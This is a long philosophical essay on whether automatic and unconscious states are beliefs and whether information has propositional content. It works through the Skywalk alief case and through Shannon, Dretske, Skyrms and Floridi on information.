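# Automatic and Unconscious Beliefs, Propositions and Information

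## Propositions, beliefs and the unconscious

A belief is the state a person is in when she takes something to be the case, such as that it is raining or that Seoul is the capital of Korea. Most philosophers of mind analyse belief as a relation between a person and a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and is either true or false. This analysis suits opinions that people hold on reflection and can put into words. But psychologists explain much behaviour by states that arise without reflection, and cognitive scientists hold that the brain stores and processes information that the person is not aware of. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether such states are beliefs, whether their contents are propositions, and whether all information has propositional content.

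A visitor on a glass balcony over a canyon says sincerely that the glass is safe, then looks down and steps back. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2008) describes a real version of this case at the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that opened in March 2007 and extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A newspaper reporter saw one woman there clutch the glass wall with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move towards the transparent centre. Montaigne, Pascal and Hume all wrote about the same puzzle, which historians know as the problem of the precipice.

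Gendler holds that the visitor believes the walkway is safe, since nobody with the least doubt would willingly step onto it. This reason is a little too strong, because people do accept small risks for a thrill, but the rest of the visitor's conduct supports the conclusion. She would say "yes" at once if someone asked her whether the glass will hold, and she would bet on it, yet she steps back. Someone who judges belief by conduct might say that she believes the glass is dangerous after all, that she believes both things, or that neither description quite fits her.

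Gendler puts the content of the visitor's fear roughly as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" The first part can be true or false, and here it is false, but "Get off!!" is a command, which can be neither. Gendler calls the visitor's automatic state an "alief", a linked cluster of representation, feeling and readiness to act whose content "need not be propositional". The reaction doesn't require a real drop. In *The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress*, 42 people stood in virtual reality on an open elevator platform that rose as high as 40 metres above a city. Their distress, heart rate and skin conductance increased, and they increased more in those with a fear of heights. These are measures of arousal, which is not true or false, and they don't show whether the participants were also in some state with the content that they might fall.

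Finally, light from the canyon floor reached the visitor's eyes, and her visual system used it to estimate the depth. So something in her carried fairly accurate information about the drop, whether or not her fear was justified. That information may not yet have been a thought of hers, but only something she needed in order to have one.

### What a proposition is

Philosophers use propositions to fill several roles. A German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who utters "Snow is white" have said the same thing in different sentences, and that thing is a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), almost all advocates of propositions also agree that propositions are what is true or false in the first instance, and that sentences are true or false only because they express propositions; that propositions are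 what people believe, doubt and know; and that propositions are what is necessary or merely possible. They disagree about what kind of thing could fill all these roles.

On the coarse-grained conception, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. If *W* is the set of all possible worlds, the sentence "The glass will hold" expresses the subset *H* of *W* containing exactly the worlds in which the glass holds. To believe that the glass will hold is to take the actual world to be in *H*. Logical notions can then be defined using sets. One proposition entails another if the first is a subset of the second, and the conjunction of two propositions is the set of worlds they share.

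On the structured conception, a proposition has parts. On a simple version of the view, the parts of the proposition expressed by "Jason loves Patty" are Jason, the relation of loving, and Patty. Defenders of this conception disagree about what the parts are and what binds them into a single thing that can be true, but they agree that the proposition has a structure similar to that of the sentence, and that one can recover from the proposition what the words contributed.

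On the coarse-grained conception, "2 + 2 = 4" and "37 is prime" express the same proposition, the set *W* of all possible worlds, because both sentences are true in every possible world. On the structured conception they express different propositions, because the first has the numbers 2 and 4, addition and identity among its parts, while the second has 37 and the property of being prime. The conceptions also differ over sentences that are not purely mathematical. "The glass will hold" and "The glass will hold and 37 is prime" are true in exactly the same worlds, so they express a single coarse-grained proposition.

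The coarse-grained conception of propositions is awkward if propositions are what people believe. A child who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 would then believe that 37 is prime, along with every other truth of mathematics, including those nobody has proved. Robert Stalnaker, the conception's best-known defender, replies that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences. The child believes that the sentence "2 + 2 = 4" expresses a truth and has no view about whether "37 is prime" does. These beliefs have different contents because there are possible worlds in which the words mean something else. Few philosophers have followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006).

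But the coarse-grained conception has advantages. Stalnaker gives the example of a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she understands what a doctor is. At some point she half believes it. A theorist of structured propositions has trouble saying which complex of parts she is related to at that point. On Stalnaker's account, she can rule out some of the worlds in which her father is not a doctor but cannot yet rule out others. Sets of worlds also do not depend on anything like a sentence, so they seem better suited than structured propositions to information in all its forms.

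### Believing a proposition

A propositional attitude is a mental state that relates a thinker to a proposition. The standard report of such a state has a subject, a verb and a "that" clause, as in "Galileo believes that the earth moves" or "Pia hopes that it will rain." Two people can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one hopes for what the other dreads. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts the attitudes by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, and is at fault if it does not. The world is supposed to come to match a desire, and a person whose desire goes unsatisfied has not made a mistake. English speakers also report attitudes without a "that" clause. "She fears that the glass will crack" reports an attitude to a proposition, but "She is afraid of the drop" has only a noun phrase for the object of her fear,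 and philosophers disagree about whether there is always a hidden proposition in such cases.

What makes an attitude a belief, as opposed to a hope or a supposition? The usual answer is its functional role, meaning the causes and effects that a state typically has. The Stanford entry on belief lists four causal relations that philosophers have often taken as characteristic:

- Reflecting on propositions that one already believes, and from which *P* plainly follows, typically causes the belief that *P*.
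- Attending to something in good conditions typically causes the belief that it has the properties it can be perceived to have.
- Believing that an action would bring about some outcome, and wanting that outcome, typically causes an intention to act, unless a stronger desire gets in the way.
- Believing that *P* typically leads one to assert that *P* when there is reason to speak sincerely.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science groups such relations into input conditions, output conditions and conditions on how a belief interacts with other mental states. The visitor's confidence in the glass fits the whole role, because she got it from evidence, walked out because of it, states it, and will draw conclusions from it. Her fear fits only in part. Looking down causes it, as looking causes beliefs, and it leads her to retreat, which would be sensible if she believed she was about to fall.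 But she does not warn the other visitors or infer that the guard is in danger, and when asked she denies that she is in danger herself. Whether a partial fit is enough for belief depends on which parts of the role one takes to be essential, and this is hard to settle by definition because each clause contains the word "typically".

It also depends on what one thinks plays the role. Representationalists hold that to believe *P* is to have a representation with that content stored in the mind and ready for use in reasoning and planning. For them, there is a further fact about whether the visitor's mind contains a representation that the glass is not safe as well as one that it is. Dispositionalists hold that to believe *P* is to be disposed to act, feel and draw conclusions in certain ways, whatever the underlying mechanism. For them, a full description of the visitor's mixed dispositions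 leaves nothing more to find out about her belief.

Most of a person's beliefs are not in mind at any given moment. An occurrent belief is one that is in mind now, and a standing belief is one that a person holds without having it in mind. The visitor's belief that steel holds up the walkway is occurrent while she reads the sign at the entrance, and it is a standing belief at lunch, when she is thinking about something else. Some writers use "occurrent" more broadly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to any attitude that is currently influencing thought or behaviour, even if the person does not notice it.

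A tacit belief is different, because the person has never stored anything with its content. Most adults believe that there are eight planets. It seems natural to say that they also believe there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, but no one could store each of these beliefs separately. A common proposal is that a person tacitly believes whatever she could quickly derive from what she has stored. Because quickness comes in degrees, this draws no sharp line between what someone tacitly believes and what she would only come to believe if she thought about it. Writers also call these beliefs "implicit", but social psychologists use that word for the attitudes they infer from indirect measures such as reaction times.

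### Automatic, unconscious and subpersonal

Standing and tacit beliefs are unconscious in the uncontroversial sense that the person is not thinking of them but could. The disputed cases are states that guide a person even though she could not bring them to mind if she tried. Describing these states requires several distinctions.

An automatic state need not be unconscious, though people often treat the two as the same. In *The four horsemen of automaticity*, the psychologist John Bargh (1994) divides automaticity into four features that can occur in different combinations: awareness (whether the person notices the process or what sets it off), intention (whether she starts it on purpose), efficiency (whether it runs with little attention or effort) and control (whether she can stop or alter it). Bargh argued that complex social behaviour rarely has all the marks of the automatic or all the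 marks of the controlled. The visitor's fear arises without intention or effort, and she has little control over it, but she is well aware of it.

Processes outside awareness can also be intended, and the standard example is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter flashes a stimulus there and makes them choose, some of them guess with high accuracy whether it was an X or an O, or a horizontal or a vertical line. They guess on purpose, because the experimenter asked them to, but they are not aware of the information that makes their guesses accurate.

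"Conscious" is itself ambiguous. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. It is access-conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. In blindsight both seem to be missing. Other writers had taken the patients' inability to reason from what is in the blind area as evidence of what phenomenal consciousness does, but Block objected that the missing access could explain this inability equally well. To separate the two kinds of consciousness, he imagined "superblindsight", in which a patient learns to prompt her own guesses until the knowledge that there is an X in the blind area simply comes to her, the way some people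 just know what time it is. She can reason from it and report it, although nothing looks like an X to her. No real patient seems to be like this, so the case shows only that the two notions differ. As a possible case of phenomenal consciousness without access, Block suggests a vivid mental image that someone has repressed, which may still have its felt quality even though the person cannot get at it.

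Block later changed the definition in *Concepts of Consciousness*, where content is access-conscious when it is actually broadcast, not merely poised, for free use in reasoning and direct control of action. This makes access consciousness an event, which takes it further from the ability that matters in a standing belief. Conscious access is the more useful notion for beliefs. A subject has conscious access to a state if, under ordinary conditions, she can bring its content to mind and report it. The visitor has conscious access to her belief about the steel supports even when she is asleep and nothing about them is being broadcast.

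The last distinction concerns whether a state belongs to a person or to a part of her. The visitor herself sees the drop, fears it and steps back. Vision scientists also describe a part of her, the early visual system, as judging depth from the slight difference between the images in the two eyes. Daniel Dennett introduced the term "subpersonal" in 1969 for explanations like this, which apply psychological words to parts of a person. Critics objected that this was a mistake, like calling hydrogen atoms wet because water is. Dennett replied that the parts behave enough like people to justify the words, and that a psychologist can break each part into simpler ones until the words are no longer needed. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, points out that the distinction was originally between kinds of explanation. Many writers now apply it to states and processes, calling them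 subpersonal if they belong to a part of the mind or brain and not to the person as a whole. Drayson warns against confusing it with Stephen Stich's distinction between beliefs and "subdoxastic" states, which store information and help to cause beliefs without being beliefs.

Not everything unconscious is subpersonal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of fluent English speakers, who say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house", though most have no idea that they are following an order. The ability is still theirs. On a rival test, a state belongs to the person if it is integrated into their behaviour, but it is unclear how much integration is required and whether reflexes count. The visitor's recoil belongs to her on a generous version of this test, but might not on one that requires voluntary action.

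### Three separate questions

These terms let us state the questions more precisely. Must a person have conscious access to a state for it to be a belief? Are the automatic and unconscious states that guide behaviour attitudes to propositions? Does every item of information have an associated proposition?

These questions are separate, but they are easy to confuse because a single picture of the mind could answer them all, on which all information comes with a proposition, every proposition in the head is believed, and some beliefs are unconscious. Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true. Suppose that the depth estimate in the visitor's visual system does come with a proposition about how far down the canyon floor is. It does not follow that the estimate is a belief, since the sign at the entrance also expresses a proposition but has no beliefs. Or suppose that the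 content of her fear is that she is in danger. The fear could then be a belief, but it could also be a kind of imagining, since people can imagine a proposition that they firmly reject.

Deciding whether beliefs must be consciously accessible does not settle the other questions. If they must be, states the subject cannot access are not beliefs, though they may still be true or false. If they need not be, unconscious beliefs are possible, but any particular automatic reaction might be only an association between heights and dread, which cannot be true or false. The visitor can describe her fear perfectly well, but whether it is a belief is still disputed.

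## What it is for a signal to carry information

The light that reaches the walkway visitor's eyes carries information about the depth of the canyon, just as tree rings carry information about the age of a tree, but neither the light nor the tree has beliefs. Philosophers who hope to explain belief in terms of information therefore have to say what it is for a signal to carry information, and whether such a signal also has content that could be true or false. Four accounts have shaped the discussion, and they differ partly because their authors wanted to measure different things.

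### Amounts of information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how an engineer can reproduce at one point a message selected at another. Messages often have meanings, but Shannon called these "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because a telephone or telegraph line has to work for every message a customer might select. The engineer needs to know how many messages are possible and how probable each one is.

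Suppose that eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job, each with an equal chance of losing, and send their boss a memo with the loser's name, "Herman". The memo reduces eight possibilities to one. That takes three halvings (eight, four, two, one), and each halving counts as one bit, so the memo carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Shannon preferred logarithms to a plain count of possibilities because they add up in the way people expect. Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, although the number of patterns that a pair of cards can show is the square of the number for one card.

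If the possibilities are not equally likely, an improbable message counts for more. A message with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits. If the employees rig the draw so that Herman loses half the time and the other seven share the remaining half equally, then "Herman" has a surprise of only 1 bit, while any other name has a surprise of about 3.8 bits. Shannon's measure of a source, which he called its entropy, is the average surprise of its messages:

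*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

The average is about 2.4 bits for the rigged draw and 3 bits for the fair draw, which is the maximum for eight possibilities. It is zero when the outcome is certain. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three reasonable requirements: the measure varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and its total stays the same when one choice is broken into two successive ones.

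The theory also covers signals that are sometimes wrong. Suppose the memo gives the wrong name once in 100 times, with the errors spread evenly over the other seven employees. A boss who reads "Herman" should assign a probability of 0.99 to Herman having lost and 1 in 700 to each of the others. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.11 bits on average. Subtracting it from the original 3 bits leaves about 2.89 bits, which is the amount of information the memo carries about the draw.

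But the number of bits does not determine who lost. In the fair draw, a memo that reads "Susan" has the same 3 bits of surprise as one that reads "Herman", and so does a memo with the wrong name. The number of bits therefore cannot distinguish the belief that Herman lost from the belief that Susan lost.

### What a sentence excludes

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, tried to supply the missing content, at least for sentences. They identified a sentence's content with the possibilities it excludes. Their example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each inhabitant has four possible combinations, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 complete descriptions of the community. The sentence "*a* is male and young, and *b* is female and young" leaves *c* entirely open. It is true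 on four descriptions and false on the other 60, and those 60 give its content. If one sentence entails another, it excludes every possibility the other excludes, so its content includes the other's.

This content is the complement of a coarse-grained proposition. If the 64 descriptions are the possible worlds, the proposition is the set of four on which the sentence is true, and the content is the set of 60 on which it is false, so each set determines the other.

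To measure how much content a sentence has, Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave each complete description a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Let *m* be the total weight of the descriptions on which a sentence is true. They then defined two measures:

- cont = 1 − *m*
- inf = log₂ (1/*m*)

With equal weights, the census sentence has *m* = 4/64, so its cont is 15/16 and its inf is 4 bits.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed two measures because people's expectations about amounts of information conflict. One expectation is that unrelated facts should add equal amounts. Learning that *a* is male has a cont of 1/2, but then learning that *a* is young adds only 1/4, and a third unrelated fact would add only 1/8. On inf, each adds exactly 1 bit. Another expectation is that two sentences together should never carry more than the sum of what each carries alone, and inf violates it. Suppose one sentence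 narrows 64 equally weighted possibilities to 32, and another narrows them to a different 32 that shares just one member with the first. Each sentence carries 1 bit, but together they leave only one possibility, which is 6 bits. They concluded that the ordinary phrase "amount of information" covers at least two notions.

On both measures, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, because it excludes no possibility. A contradiction excludes every possibility, so it has the most content, with a cont of 1 and an infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, remarking that a self-contradictory sentence is "too informative to be true". Their measures are of how much a speaker rules out by asserting a sentence, whether or not it is true. If information is instead what a hearer can learn, the result is absurd. Luciano Floridi later avoided it by requiring information to be true, as the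 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains.

The theory also does little to explain the information carried by light or tree rings. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proposed replacing the information in a sound wave with the information in the sentence that such a wave has occurred. But that sentence describes the wave, and we usually want information about a signal's source.

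### Dretske's condition

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted an account of the information in signals of every kind, including those that nobody sends, and he wanted to build knowledge and belief out of it. In the definition from Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, *r* is a signal, *s* is some thing at the source, *F* is a property, and *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* exactly when

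*p*(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and *p*(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability that there is some petrol is 1, and the driver did not already know this. The employees' memo is Dretske's example, from the 1981 book that the précis summarises. If the memo is never wrong, it raises the boss's probability that Herman lost from 1/8 to 1, and so carries the information that he lost. It also carries any information nested in this, meaning anything that follows from it, such as that Susan did not lose. The information a signal carries also depends on what the boss already knows. If she knows that either Herman or Susan lost, a note reading "not Susan" carries the information that Herman did.

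The probabilities have to reflect a lawful connection, not a coincidence. Two rooms may both be at 72°F, but the thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because it would have read 72°F whatever the temperature next door. Information in this sense is also always true, since a signal cannot make it certain that Herman lost if he did not. Dretske held that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Information also exists whether or not anybody notices it. In Dretske's view, it was in the world before there were minds, and minds developed out of it.

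Now let the memo be wrong once in 100 times. The probability that Herman lost, given the memo, is 0.99, and Dretske's condition fails. The memo does not carry the information that Herman lost, even on the occasions when he did. That sounds harsh, and Dretske gave three reasons for insisting on 1:

- With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could give a probability of 0.91 to *s*'s being *F* and 0.91 to its being *G* but only 0.82 to its being both. It would carry each piece of information without carrying the two together.
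- Information should survive copying. If *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* should carry the information that *A*. Dretske called this the xerox principle. With any threshold below 1, small errors at each link can add up until the last signal falls short.
- Information should be enough for knowledge. Somebody who draws a ball blindly from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that she has the information that it is red.

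The philosopher of science Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied by accepting the first two points. Conclusions that rest on several uncertain premises are less certain than each premise, and people who pass on reports expect them to deteriorate. Suppes added cases in which information is only probable. A secretary who knows a lawyer's travel plans has information about where the lawyer is without knowing where he is. Every real Geiger counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, but it would be absurd to say that an experiment with one conveyed no information. These replies do not undermine Dretske's example of the bag, but that example supports a conclusion about knowledge. One could agree that knowledge requires a probability of 1 and still say that the draw from the bag gives some information about the colour of the ball.

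Dretske also defended his definition by appealing to background assumptions, which he called "channel conditions". The spring in a voltmeter could break at any moment, but engineers who describe the needle as carrying information about the voltage treat the spring as sound and give its breaking a probability of zero. This assumption lets the voltmeter meet Dretske's condition, but it is unclear whether a similar one should apply to the memo. If the errors come from a clerk who sometimes writes down the wrong name, the memo fails the condition, unless we take the clerk's accuracy for granted as we did the spring's soundness. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, argued on grounds like these that a signal carries information only relative to an idealisation that somebody has chosen. Dretske admitted a pragmatic element here and replied that our concept of knowledge contains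 the same element. The admission is a bigger problem for him than for most theorists, because on his account information existed before there was anyone to choose an idealisation. Chater also doubted that the definition owed much to Shannon, since it uses only the difference between certainty and anything less, with no bits or averages. He restated it in ordinary propositional logic.

### Changes in probability

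The philosopher Brian Skyrms keeps the probabilities and drops the requirement of certainty. In *Signals* (2010) he identifies the content of a signal with the way it changes the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, sets out the mathematics and defends the view. For each state, we divide its probability given the signal by its probability beforehand and take the logarithm of the result:

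log₂ [*p*(state | signal) / *p*(state)]

The content of a signal is a list, or vector, with one entry for each state. An entry is positive if the signal makes that state more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if it makes no difference.

For the memo that is wrong once in 100 times, the entry for Herman is log₂ (0.99 / 0.125), or about +2.99 bits. The entry for each other employee is log₂ (0.00143 / 0.125), or about −6.45 bits. Weighting the entries by the new probabilities and adding them gives about 2.89 bits, the same as Shannon's method gave. The table shows how the accounts diverge as the memo becomes less reliable.

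| How often the memo is wrong | Entry for Herman | Entry for each other employee | Average | Does it meet Dretske's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | +3 | −∞ | 3 | Yes |
| 1 time in 100 | +2.99 | −6.45 | 2.89 | No |
| 1 time in 2 | +2 | −0.81 | 0.60 | No |
| 7 times in 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

In the last row, the memo is no better than a name picked at random, and both accounts agree that it carries no information about the draw. In the rows before it, Skyrms's list weakens gradually, while Dretske's condition fails as soon as there is any chance of error. Unlike Shannon's amount, the list also shows which employee the memo points to. A memo reading "Susan" would have the same entries in a different order, with the positive one under Susan's name.

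Isaac points out that this use of the mathematics is as old as Shannon's. Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park used logarithms of probabilities to measure how strongly a string of coded letters supported one setting of the German Enigma machine over another. They cared most about meaning, because they wanted to read the messages.

Suppose that Susan lost and the faulty memo reads "Herman". On Dretske's account, the memo does not carry the information that Herman lost. On Skyrms's, it has the same content as every other memo that reads "Herman", and that content will mislead the boss. But nothing on the list is false, because the memo did make it much more probable that Herman lost, given the evidence the boss had. Skyrms also claims that propositional content is a special case of such a list. The question of whether such a list can be false at all bears on this claim, which other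 philosophers dispute.

### Analog and digital information

Shannon, Dretske and Skyrms all allow that a thermometer carries information, though it has no beliefs. Dretske attributed part of the difference between carrying information and having beliefs to how a system codes its information. In *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) says that a signal carries the information that *s* is *F* in digital form if it carries no more specific information about *s* than that, and in analog form if it does. This differs from ordinary usage, in which an analog device varies continuously and a digital one has separate states.

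The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information digitally, because it tells a listener nothing else about the cup. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, because it must also show roughly how much coffee there is and what shape the cup is. Every signal carries its most specific information digitally. Expressing a photograph's most specific information would take an enormously long sentence.

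Dretske described a simple machine that turns analog information into digital. A speedometer registers a car's speed in whole miles per hour from 0 to 99. It feeds a device that sounds one of four tones, which correspond roughly to the four gears. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49. If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the speedometer carries about 6.6 bits, while the third tone carries only 2, because it narrows 100 possibilities to 25. A driver who hears only the tone can't tell 32 miles per hour from 43. This loss makes the tone a classification, because the device treats different speeds as the same. For Dretske, recognising something always involves discarding information. A computer that merely passed on every detail of a printed A would not have recognised it as an A.

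Dretske thought sensory experience was like the speedometer and belief was like the tone. Someone who glances round a well-lit room with 28 people in it may see all 28. Her experience then carries the information that there are 28, but she does not believe this, because she has not counted. A child with good eyesight may get more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does. But until she learns to extract the information that it is a daffodil from everything else she sees, she sees daffodils without believing that they are daffodils. Similarly, the visitor's visual system could register the depth of the canyon in detail before she had any belief about how deep it is.

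The tone device still has no beliefs. Its ranges are fixed, and it cannot learn to sound the third tone only between 30 and 35 miles per hour. Dretske thought a state could have the content of a belief only in a system that can learn.

### False beliefs and the learning period

Beliefs can be false, but in Dretske's sense a signal carries the information that something is so only if it is so. A child who sees an airplane and says "bird" believes that it is a bird, but nothing in her head carries the information that it is a bird, because it isn't one. So the content of her belief cannot be the information that her present state carries. The same problem arises for the visitor if her fear on the walkway is a belief that she is in danger. If the glass is going to hold, no signal carries the information that it will break.

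Dretske argued that a belief gets its content from what happened during learning. Mapmakers use blue ink to carry information about water, so a blue patch printed by mistake in the middle of a desert still means water. Nobody assigns meanings to structures in the brain, but he proposed that learning does something similar. An adult shows a child robins and ducks and corrects her mistakes until some structure in her brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. After that, the structure has the content "bird" whenever it is active, so if an airplane activates it, the child misrepresents the airplane as a bird.

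The same history helps explain another difference between information and belief. A signal that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen, because a law of nature connects the two. But a child can have beliefs about water and none about oxygen. Dretske replied that the content of the child's belief depends on which properties of the signals cause her response. If we show her air or rust, which contain oxygen but are not water, she does not say "water".

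But that test raises a problem for the bird example. If an airplane sets off the child's bird structure a week after her lessons end, it would very probably have set it off during the lessons, had one flown past. If airplanes were a relevant possibility during the lessons, the structure's activity never made it certain that a bird was present, so it carried only the information that something was a bird or an airplane. The child then makes no mistake about the airplane, because she truly believes that it is a bird or an airplane. If airplanes were not a relevant possibility, the structure did carry the information that something was a bird, but only because we excluded airplanes, and we need a reason to include them once the lessons are over. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor used it to argue against Dretske.

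Dretske could say that the adult would have corrected the child if an airplane had come along, so the lessons were about birds, not birds or airplanes. This reply is natural for a child with a teacher, but it relies on the teacher already having the concept of a bird, and Dretske wanted to explain how minds could arise from information that existed before them. It also does not cover animals that learn without a teacher. Wu (2026) makes a related criticism in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, arguing that a system must already be organised in the right way for one of its states to acquire the function of responding to something, and that the learning period does not explain how it came to be organised that way.

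Fodor's alternative does not rely on a learning period. On his account, airplanes would not set off the child's bird structure if birds did not, but birds would still set it off if the child learned to tell airplanes from birds. He held that this one-way dependence makes the airplane cases errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published a first version in 1987 and refined it in 1990. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues that neither proposal succeeds, and that Dretske's appeal to learning does not show how misrepresentation is possible. Other philosophers, including Dretske in later work, turned to biological function. On their view, a state can have the job of indicating birds as a heart has the job of pumping blood, and either can fail to do its job.

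## Whether every item of information entails a proposition

On Shannon's account, the information in the employees' memo is a number of bits. On Dretske's, it is a condition that the memo makes certain, and on Skyrms's, it is a list of changes in probability. Only Dretske's condition, that Herman lost, is plainly true or false. Some philosophers and neuroscientists nevertheless hold that all information comes with a proposition. They could mean at least four things by this. The rings in a tree stump, which carry information about the tree's age, can illustrate the differences.

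- Identity: the information is a proposition, such as the proposition that the tree lived for 40 years.
- Content: the information has a proposition as its content, as a belief does, and may have other features too, such as a physical form.
- Determination: the information fixes a proposition, so that there can be no difference in the proposition without some difference in the information.
- Description: somebody could describe the information correctly by stating a proposition.

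The claim that every item of information can be described by a proposition is very weak, since a proposition can describe a pebble whether or not the pebble carries any information. The claim that every item determines a proposition is stronger, but an item could determine a proposition without being one or having one as its content. Every circle determines an area, though no circle is an area, and a red circle and a blue one can determine the same area. Similarly, an item of information might determine a proposition that leaves out much of what the item carries. Anyone who holds that every item is a proposition, or has one as its content, must also accept that every item determines one, so most of the argument has been about determination.

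### The argument from possibilities

The usual case for determination has three premises:

1. An item of information bears on how things are.
2. It does so by distinguishing among possibilities, since it fits some ways things could be and not others.
3. A set of ways things could be is a proposition.

It follows that every item of information determines a proposition, the set of possibilities that it fits. The argument relies on the coarse-grained conception of propositions that Stalnaker defends and applies to conversation. Kamp, Groenendijk and Stokhof (2005), in *Information and Philosophy of Language*, credit him with the idea of a common ground, the information that speaker and hearer share. Stalnaker models it as the set of possible worlds that fit everything the two take for granted. When the hearer accepts an assertion, the worlds in which it is false drop out of the set. Van Benthem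 and Martinez (2007), in *The Stories of Logic and Information*, call this general conception "information as range".

The argument works well for Carnap and Bar-Hillel's census sentence and for a memo that is never wrong, since both exclude some possibilities. But it depends on the premise that a set of possibilities is a proposition, which anyone who thinks propositions have parts will reject. In an example from Chater, an observer shouts "Hurrah!" whenever a British coin lands heads. If every coin in use bears the Queen, the shout carries the information that the coin fell heads, that the Queen's head is facing up, and that a monarch's head is facing up. In every case the set-up allows, these are either all true or all false, so they count as one coarse-grained proposition but three structured ones, and nothing about the shout singles out one of the three.

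Chater then supposes that the thrower draws from a collection of old coins, half of them with kings. The proposition that the Queen's head is facing up now excludes more than the proposition that the coin fell heads. If the collection includes foreign coins, some with presidents, the proposition about a monarch also excludes more than the one about heads. Which propositions exclude the same possibilities therefore depends on which coins are possible. On the structured conception, the shout does not determine a single proposition, because it fits several equally well. On the coarse-grained conception it does, but only once somebody has settled the range of possibilities.

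The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, doubts that there is always a fact about what the range of possibilities is. His target is a theory that ties a system's consciousness to the information in its states, but his point applies more generally. Suppose two physically identical photodiodes, which are simple light sensors, each sit in a closed box. An experimenter will later open one box but never the other. Both sensors register the same darkness, but darkness excludes the possibility of light only for the sensor that could meet light, so only that sensor's state would carry information. Brette thinks that theorists have attributed to the sensor a range of possibilities that exists only for the observer who specified it.

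Larissa Albantakis, who works on the theory, replied that it holds background conditions fixed as they are now, so the future of the lid makes no difference. She added that a system need not know its possible states for them to matter to what it is. This reply may save the theory of consciousness, but it relies on a rule about which possibilities to count, and Brette had asked where such rules come from. The safest version of the argument is that an item of information determines a coarse-grained proposition relative to a range of possibilities. Engineers and experimenters usually have good reasons for choosing one range over another, but it is harder to say which range is right for tree rings that nobody is examining.

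### Whether information must be true

In *What is information for an organism?*, Brette also argues more directly that information is propositional. He rejects the common view in neuroscience that a variable in the brain is informative if it covaries with something in the world, because he thinks no value is informative by itself. The number 100 is information only for someone who knows that it is the number of square metres in his apartment, and who knows what square metres and apartments are. Brette says that information must be propositional because it has to be true or false. By this standard, a sentence that names Donald Trump as the winner of an election is information, but his name alone is not.

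If information is true or false, the natural conclusion is that it has a proposition as its content, not that it is one. Sentences and beliefs are also true or false, and they are not propositions. The example of the bare name is also doubtful. The employees' memo contained only the name "Herman", yet the boss learned from it who had lost, because she knew what the memo was for. Brette can accept this, since he also requires an agent with knowledge. But then his argument does not apply to tree rings or brain variables, which he would say, against Dretske, carry no information until somebody knows what they indicate.

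Israel and Perry (1991), in *What is information?*, hold that facts carry information without the need for an agent, and that the informational content of a fact is a true proposition. Their *Information and Architecture* (1991) gives the example of a doctor's office where the staff always shake thermometers down after use and store them in a cool place. If one of these thermometers now reads 39 °C, the reading carries the information that whoever used it last had a temperature of 39 °C. Israel and Perry call this reflexive information, because it is about whatever stands in a certain relation to the signal itself. It depends only on constraints, which are regularities such as the office's routine and the behaviour of mercury. If we add the connecting fact that Ann was the last to use the thermometer, the reading also carries the incremental information that Ann had a temperature of 39 °C.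 So the reading has propositional content, but which proposition it carries depends on which connecting facts we hold fixed.

Israel and Perry's content is always true. In *How to Account for Information*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi likewise defines semantic information as data that are well-formed, meaningful and true. He contrasts it with propositions and beliefs, which need not be true. On this definition, the false proposition that the earth has two moons is not an item of information, so the two categories cannot be the same, although a true proposition could still be an item of information.

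Floridi's main argument, as Lundgren sets it out, rests on how adjectives work. A male constable is both male and a constable, but a false constable is not a constable. According to Floridi, "false information" works like "false constable", so we cannot split it into the claims that something is information and that it is false. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, object that this argument assumes its conclusion. People who think that information can be false will understand "false information" in the same way as "false proposition" or "false testimony", which can both be split like this.

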